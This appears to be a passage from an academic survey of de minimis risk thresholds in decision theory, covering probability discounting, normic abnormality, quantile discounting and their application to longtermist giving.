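For a single chemical, the global calculation is easier than they suggest. A regulator can multiply 10⁻⁷ by 100 million to get 10 expected deaths, and a tail discounter who evaluates the whole licensing decision will count almost all of them, because they are no longer in the tail. Combining many chemicals is harder. A thousand with the same effect would bring the expected deaths to 10,000. Regulators can partly allow for this. A publication of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes ways to group risks, such as adding up everything a facility releases or everything found in drinking water. It also notes that the Food and Drug Administration uses strict criteria to allow for accumulation. Such groupings limit the total without requiring regulators to forecast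 everything, though someone still has to decide what belongs in a group.

They are less help when many people each make their own decision. Suppose each of 100 million drivers imposes a 10⁻⁷ risk of death on others and could remove it for ten cents. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the precaution is worth a dollar per driver. But if every driver applies the threshold, they all ignore the risk. Together they save $10 million and fail to prevent ten expected deaths, which would have been worth $100 million. This happens even though no driver has miscalculated a probability and no regulator has split one decision into many.

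### Thresholds as shortcuts

Adler offers a more modest defence. He argues that a fully rational decision-maker would have no use for thresholds, because the expected social welfare of a policy a depends on any outcome O as follows:

EW(a) = P(O | a) · EW(O, a) + [1 − P(O | a)] · EW(not O, a)

Here P(O | a) is the probability of O under the policy, and EW(O, a) is the expected welfare if O then occurs. As O becomes less probable, its weight shrinks smoothly, with no threshold below which it stops counting. This argument will not persuade Monton, who rejects expected utility theory. But Adler finds no better support for a threshold in theories of rights. Someone might play Russian roulette with another person for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the low probability does not seem to excuse the killing.

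Real officials have limited time and cannot list every possible outcome. Adler says a threshold may save them enough effort to justify its errors, for instance by screening out minor hazards before a detailed analysis. He warns that a threshold can seem more worthwhile than it is if the ignored outcomes have a substantial total probability and differ systematically from the rest. He also finds no good method for choosing among shortcuts, because an official could learn exactly what a shortcut would miss only by doing the full analysis it was meant to avoid.

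Lundgren and Stefánsson think accumulation undermines this defence as well, since officials must examine their whole portfolio of risks before they know which to ignore. That seems too strong, because a cautious threshold for each chemical, though imperfect, may do better than an analysis nobody has time to finish. But Adler's defence cannot justify ignoring a possibility *however much is at stake*. In Pascal's mugging, the full calculation takes one multiplication, so Pascal saves almost no effort by skipping it.

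In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) approach the dispute from risk analysis, arguing that critics have relied mostly on probabilities. They also consider accounts of risk based on uncertainty. The same probability can rest on very different knowledge. Someone may give heads a probability of 0.5 because she knows the coin is fair, or because she knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. One might therefore ignore a small risk only when there is strong evidence that it is small.

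In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded by clarifying their argument about local and global application. They had already anticipated a knowledge condition in their original paper, arguing that the same problems return at whatever level of uncertainty a threshold applies. The chemical example supports this, because strong evidence that the risk is 10⁻⁷ per person makes the regulator more confident that about ten people will die. A knowledge condition can guard against careless estimates, but it doesn't prevent small risks from adding up.

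### Ignoring the abnormal

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes a threshold that does not use probability. Before drilling into a wall, a homeowner learns that one in 10,000 similar houses contains asbestos, half of them the blue kind and half the brown, so each kind has a probability of 1/20,000. Under a probability threshold of 1/15,000, the homeowner may ignore the risk of each kind separately, but not the combined risk of asbestos. Whether the homeowner may drill therefore depends on whether the two kinds are listed as one outcome or two.

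Tail discounting avoids this problem, as it did with the four prizes. But Martin Smith also objects to relying on probability to decide which risks to ignore. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a small chance of a fatal accident. They would not enter an innocent person in a lottery that kills whoever draws the one marked ticket, even if it had so many tickets that a death was more likely on the drive.

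He explains the difference by how *abnormal* each death would be. A fatal crash on a short, familiar drive would call for a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Drawing the marked ticket would not, because every ticket is equally normal. He gives each outcome a whole-number degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal, and adopts the rule

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

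An agent may ignore outcomes above a chosen degree of abnormality, then calculate expected utility from the rescaled probabilities of the rest. Having asbestos of either kind is exactly as abnormal as having the less abnormal of the two, so the homeowner cannot make the risk negligible by dividing it in two. Since some ticket must be drawn in the death lottery, every ticket has an abnormality of degree 0, and the agent may never ignore any of them.

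The proposal also allows an agent to keep her wallet when a stranger makes an absurd threat. But it doesn't solve the problem of the St. Petersburg game. A run of fifty tails is as normal as any other sequence of fifty flips, so by the reasoning about lottery tickets, the agent isn't allowed to ignore it, and the game is again worth an infinite price.

The rule also has trouble with small risks that add up. Martin Smith describes a damaged roof that rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is about 18%. But if each failure would be abnormal, so would the collapse, and an agent may be permitted to move in without considering it. Smith leaves this problem open, noting that a stricter threshold just for such cases would seem ad hoc. The chemical example raises the same problem on a larger scale. If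 each person's death would be sufficiently abnormal, the regulator may ignore the deaths even at the global level, where at least one is almost certain.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, return to the playground paints. If the chemical harms only children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition, an agent who ignores abnormal outcomes still sees no difference between the paints. The same tiebreaker would answer this objection. They also note that diseases such as hypothyroidism are abnormal but cheap to treat, so it can be a mistake to ignore them. This example is less convincing, because a bodily disorder need not be abnormal in Martin Smith's sense, which depends on the agent's evidence. They respond to this concern with illnesses that have vague symptoms or none, such as some early cancers.

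Their strongest example is radon. Where some radon is normal, an extreme concentration would be abnormal and far more dangerous. An agent may then have to consider the moderate danger but be allowed to ignore the worst one. Describing both as "harmful radon" would prevent the agent from ignoring the extreme level, since the combined outcome is as normal as its more normal part. But Martin Smith accepts that a finer description can make part of an outcome negligible. He proves that the results eventually stop changing as the descriptions become finer, and by then each outcome has a single degree of abnormality. The extreme concentration is then a separate outcome, and the agent may ignore it if its abnormality is above the threshold.

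## Applying the rule to the far future

*Longtermism* is the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter most morally. The argument for it relies on multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes, and Kosonen thinks one of the most plausible ways it might fail is that we should discount such probabilities.

The usual example is spending to prevent human extinction. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%. Suppose a tenth of that risk comes from biotechnology. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that $250 billion spent on biosecurity would cut such a risk by at least 1% of its size. If every dollar does equal good, one dollar lowers the probability of extinction by

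0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 / (2.5 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Ten billion people per century for a billion years would make 10¹⁷ future lives. If a dollar raises the chance of that future by 4 in 10¹⁷, it adds about four lives in expectation. By comparison, malaria nets save roughly one life for every $4,000.

The inputs are rough. The cost estimate is older than the COVID-19 pandemic, and the specialists in the 2023 study gave a median extinction risk of 6%, not 1%. But the figure of 10¹⁷ lives matters most. Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk r and, if humanity survives it, contains v lives. Surviving this century is then worth v/r lives in expectation, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

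f · r × v/r = f · v.

With 11 billion people living 80 years each, v is about 14 billion. A dollar cuts the total risk by a fraction of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so adding one life now costs about $18,000, and the nets are better value.

Longtermists often reply that the risk may not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which extinction becomes much less likely. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that this leads to 10¹⁷ lives, a dollar adds 0.004 lives in expectation, or one life for $250. Someone who maximizes expected value can extend the argument to much smaller probabilities. Nick Bostrom has estimated that a civilization spread across space could support 10⁵² lives in digital form, and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of that is worth 10³⁴ lives. A discounter will ignore a chance that small, but it is less clear whether she can avoid the longtermist conclusion.

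### Is catastrophe too unlikely to count?

The total risk of extinction is too large for the rule to ignore. Even a 1% risk would be a hundred times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 6. Naive discounting could make even that risk negligible by splitting it into a separate tiny risk for each hour in which disaster could strike, but Kosonen rightly treats this as an objection to naive discounting.

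Some individual dangers are much less likely. Kosonen puts the chance that an asteroid will end humanity in the next hundred years at 1 in 15 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a chance that small, but Monton would not. A tail discounter would still count it, because she ignores only the best and worst outcomes, and extinction is probably neither. The future could be much better than extinction, or worse if it contains enough human and animal suffering. If both possibilities have probabilities above the threshold, extinction falls between the outcomes she ignores at either end, however unlikely it is.

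### How large a future does the argument need?

Discounting might instead exclude the largest futures, such as those with space settlement or digital minds. Kosonen asks whether enough people would remain. In her example, a donor has $10,000, which would save 2.5 lives if spent on malaria nets. The donor could also fund AI safety, which is work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, or efforts against pandemics or asteroids. The last column assumes a constant population of 11 billion and 80-year lives.

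| Donation | Reduction in extinction risk | Future lives needed to match the nets | Expected lifespan humanity needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The case for AI safety can hold even if humanity's future is quite short. Humanity has an expected lifespan of 265 years if its annual risk of extinction is about 0.38%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century corresponds to about 0.18% per year, which gives a longer expected future than the case requires. The calculation also doesn't depend on an unlikely distant future, because at an annual risk of 0.38%, the next 2,000 years account for 264 of the 265 expected years. Humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving that long.

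The other two causes, pandemic prevention and asteroid detection, depend on more optimistic assumptions about how long humanity will last. Kosonen cites an expected lifespan of at least 87,000 years if only natural risks threaten humanity, which would mean about 12 trillion more lives. That is too few for either cause. A million years, roughly the average for a hominin species, would mean 140 trillion, just enough for pandemic prevention. For asteroid detection, humanity would have to last for much of the billion years or so that Earth will remain habitable.

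The case for AI safety also depends on what money can achieve. Kosonen borrows two assumptions from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill: that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century, and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by a relative 1%. The 0.1% figure is cautious, since the median estimate among AI researchers in a survey published in 2018 was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, with no time limit. The estimate of what $1 billion would achieve is closer to a guess. If the money achieved a thousandth as much, the donor would need 25 trillion future lives, or about 180,000 years at the same population. Discounting the largest possible futures therefore weakens the case for some causes more than others, and a modest future can still be enough to justify some of them.

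### One donor among many

The donor might accept all this and object that *her* money will almost certainly make no difference. This is the most natural way to use discounting against longtermism. She can divide the possibilities into three states: AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, it causes one only if she keeps her money, or it causes none either way. The second state has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores that state, her donation achieves nothing, and she should buy nets.

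With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, however, she may ignore only the asteroid donation, because her chances of making a difference to AI or pandemics are well above that threshold. The objection works only with a threshold closer to Buffon's or Condorcet's and a reason to divide the states in this way. Kosonen finds the division arbitrary.

Kosonen's more general answer concerns groups. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and a million crews can each launch a rocket at a small cost. Each rocket has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Under Buffon's threshold, every crew ignores that chance and saves the cost of launching, so the asteroid hits. If they had all launched, the chance of an impact would have been below 0.005%. Like the drivers who each ignored a small risk to others, the crews all follow the rule and together produce a result that is worse by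 the rule's own standard.

To avoid this, Kosonen suggests that agents ask whether they and others *together* have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. On her figures, $1 billion for AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is just above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so whether the collective reply succeeds depends on the threshold. With the survey's 5% instead of 0.1%, the reduction is 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

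The reply still lets Pascal refuse the mugger. If a googolplex of people received the same offer, their chances would not add up, because they would all depend on whether the mugger has magical powers. The rockets differ because each has an independent chance of success.

Kosonen offers several possible reasons for one donor to act on a group's probability of making a difference. Groups may have duties that their members share. A person may help to bring about a result even if it would have happened without her. Rule consequentialists think she should follow the rule whose general acceptance has the best results. According to evidential decision theory, she should treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will do, so donating could raise her probability that enough others will donate too.

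None of these reasons fits discounting perfectly. The evidential answer fails when other people's choices have little connection with the donor's. A utilitarian who compares only her own options has no obvious reason to consider what a group could do if she cannot influence it. The donor must also decide whether the group includes only people alive now or also future generations and perhaps intelligent aliens. If she leaves some agents out, the asteroid problem can arise again between her and them. If she includes everyone, she may hardly ever discount, and what she should do may depend on how many agents in another galaxy face similar choices.

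Kosonen argues that longtermism survives whether or not the collective reply works. If the reply works, the donor must count her contribution. If it fails, discounting leads groups to disaster and is itself implausible. The second half of this argument is weaker. It gives the donor a reason to abandon discounting, but if she keeps the rule despite this problem, her objection to longtermism still stands.

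### Small changes to a middling probability

Tail discounting doesn't support the donor's objection. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes a small probability from a small difference in probability. One vote slightly raises a candidate's already fair chance of winning, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance. Similarly, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving whether or not the donor gives.

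Suppose extinction has a probability of 1/6 and a value of 0, while survival has a probability of 5/6 and a value of V. With a threshold of 0.001, removing the tails gives a value of

(5/6 − 0.001)V / 0.998.

A donation that raises the chance of survival by ε adds εV/0.998, slightly more than the εV a maximizer would count. As in Barrett's research example, the outcomes at stake are too probable to be discarded with the tails. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and V is 10¹⁷ lives, the tail discounter values the donation at about ten million lives and chooses it over the nets.

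Cramer's cap on utility can have the same result. If survival would probably lead to a future with a value close to the cap, saving a few more lives adds almost nothing, but preventing extinction still adds a great deal. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can then be worth more than saving a few lives for certain.

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* generalizes the difficulty. Cibinel starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none seems negligible, such as the one with 10,000 tickets that each win a different prize. A discounter needs a procedure that keeps those outcomes while ignoring the mugger's promise. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of orthodox decision theory or leads to cyclic preferences. Tail discounting handles the lottery well, but it gives full weight to tiny changes like the donor's. Cibinel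 argues that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help, because the same two problems return.

### A cycle of improvements

A discounter who wants to ignore small differences as well as small probabilities can use what Tarsney calls *quantile discounting*. She lines up each prospect's outcomes as in tail discounting, then compares the two lines point by point. She prefers X to Y if

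- Y is better than X over a total length of at most t, and
- X is better than Y over a total length of at least T, where T is no more than 1 − t.

How much better Y is over the ignored part makes no difference. If t is one in a million, the donor prefers the nets to an AI donation that changes the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, whatever the initial chance. She could not reach this verdict with tail discounting.

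It comes at the price of a cycle. Suppose four states each have a probability of 1/4, t is 0.3 and T is 0.7. The numbers below are the values of the outcomes:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

B is better than A over three quarters of the line and worse over the other quarter. The agent ignores that quarter, so she prefers B to A. For the same reason, she prefers C to B, D to C, and A to D. If all four options are available, she prefers some other option to whichever one she picks.

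With slightly different numbers, she ends up worse off. Starting from a sure 5, she moves to (1, 6, 6, 6), then (2, 2, 7, 7), then (3, 3, 3, 8), and finally a sure 4. Each trade raises her payoff by 1 in three states and lowers it by 4 in the other. The loss falls in a different state each time, so after four trades she has 1 less in every state.

Tarsney proves that the problem extends beyond quantile discounting. Suppose an agent always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability between two outcomes, however good or bad those outcomes are. If every outcome can be improved, and she prefers a better sure outcome to a worse one, her preferences must contain a cycle. This is because she can divide the probabilities into equal parts, each small enough to ignore, and accept a large loss in one part at a time.

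With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the cycle takes at least 10¹⁵ steps, more than any trader could offer. Exploitation is therefore a remote worry, but the agent still needs to know which option is best when she can choose from the whole list. Tarsney prefers to allow gaps in the agent's preferences. She may begin with no preference between most of the options and form one with each trade. By the time she is offered the sure 4, she already ranks what she holds at least as high as the sure 5 she started with, so she refuses.

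### Value that nobody can change

Even quantile discounting may not justify choosing the nets, because the comparison has so far left out most of the value in the world. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, considers agents who care about the total amount of value, including value their choices cannot affect. They don't know how much of this unaffected value there is, and this *background uncertainty* is the same whatever they choose. They are like a young investor who cares only about her total wealth at retirement and doesn't know what her other assets will be worth.

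Suppose one option saves a life for certain, and another has a 50% chance of saving three. Considered alone, neither stochastically dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save three. Now add a background total, measured in lives, that is equally likely to be any number in a very wide range, each with probability q. The certain option brings the total up to a given target only if the background is exactly one short, which has probability q. The gamble does so if it pays off and the background is one, two or three short, which has probability ½ × 3q = 1.5q. The gamble is therefore more likely to reach any target well inside the range.

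Tarsney shows that, with enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected value stochastically dominates its rival. An agent who accepts stochastic dominance must then choose the dominant option, even if she rejects expected utility theory.

The edges of the range matter, and so does the size of the prize. Suppose the probability density of the background falls off exponentially on both sides of its midpoint, shrinking by a factor of e every b lives. A long shot with a probability p of adding V lives then dominates a sure gain of s lives exactly when

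p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/b)) / (1 − e^(−V/b)).

If s and V are both much smaller than b, this is approximately p · V ≥ s, the test a maximizer would use. If V is much larger than b, the test becomes approximately p ≥ s/b, and increasing the prize no longer helps, because a long shot can raise the probability of reaching a target by at most p. If the background followed a bell curve, the long shot would never dominate, because the tails thin out so quickly that a total that fell short of a very low target would almost certainly do so by less than the sure gain.

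For Kosonen's donor, s is 2.5 lives. If the future at stake is very large, b must be at least 2.5/p, which is 25 billion lives for AI safety, 125 trillion for pandemics and 83,000 trillion for asteroids. These are the same numbers of lives that each donation needed to match the nets. Animals could make uncertainty about the value already in the world very large. If 10¹⁸ vertebrates have lived, and each counts for a ten-thousandth of a human life, together they count for as much as 100 trillion human lives, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average.

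If b is 100 trillion, the AI donation beats the nets by a wide margin, the pandemic donation narrowly fails, and the asteroid donation fails clearly. The pandemic result is sensitive to the assumptions. With the 1% extinction risk and biotechnology's one-tenth share from the opening calculation, $10,000 reduces the risk by 4 × 10⁻¹³, and b needs to be only about 6 trillion, so the donation passes. But if survival has only a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a vast future, the required b rises a hundredfold and the donation fails again.

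Where the long shot does dominate, tail discounters must choose it. Quantile discounters must choose it too, because the nets do no better at any point on the line. An agent can avoid this result by caring only about the difference she makes, as in Barrett's comparison with the status quo, but that method makes her preferences shift.

The argument fails when the chance of success is small enough relative to the burden. Suppose someone could wear full protective equipment every day in case she is carrying an undetected pathogen that would end humanity. She puts the burden at a hundredth of a life and the chance that the equipment prevents extinction at 10⁻²⁵. A maximizer who expects 10⁵² future lives would wear it. For the precaution to dominate, b would have to be at least 10²³ lives, a billion times the figure for past vertebrates. If b is 100 trillion, a quantile discounter with a threshold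 of one in a million would not wear the equipment.
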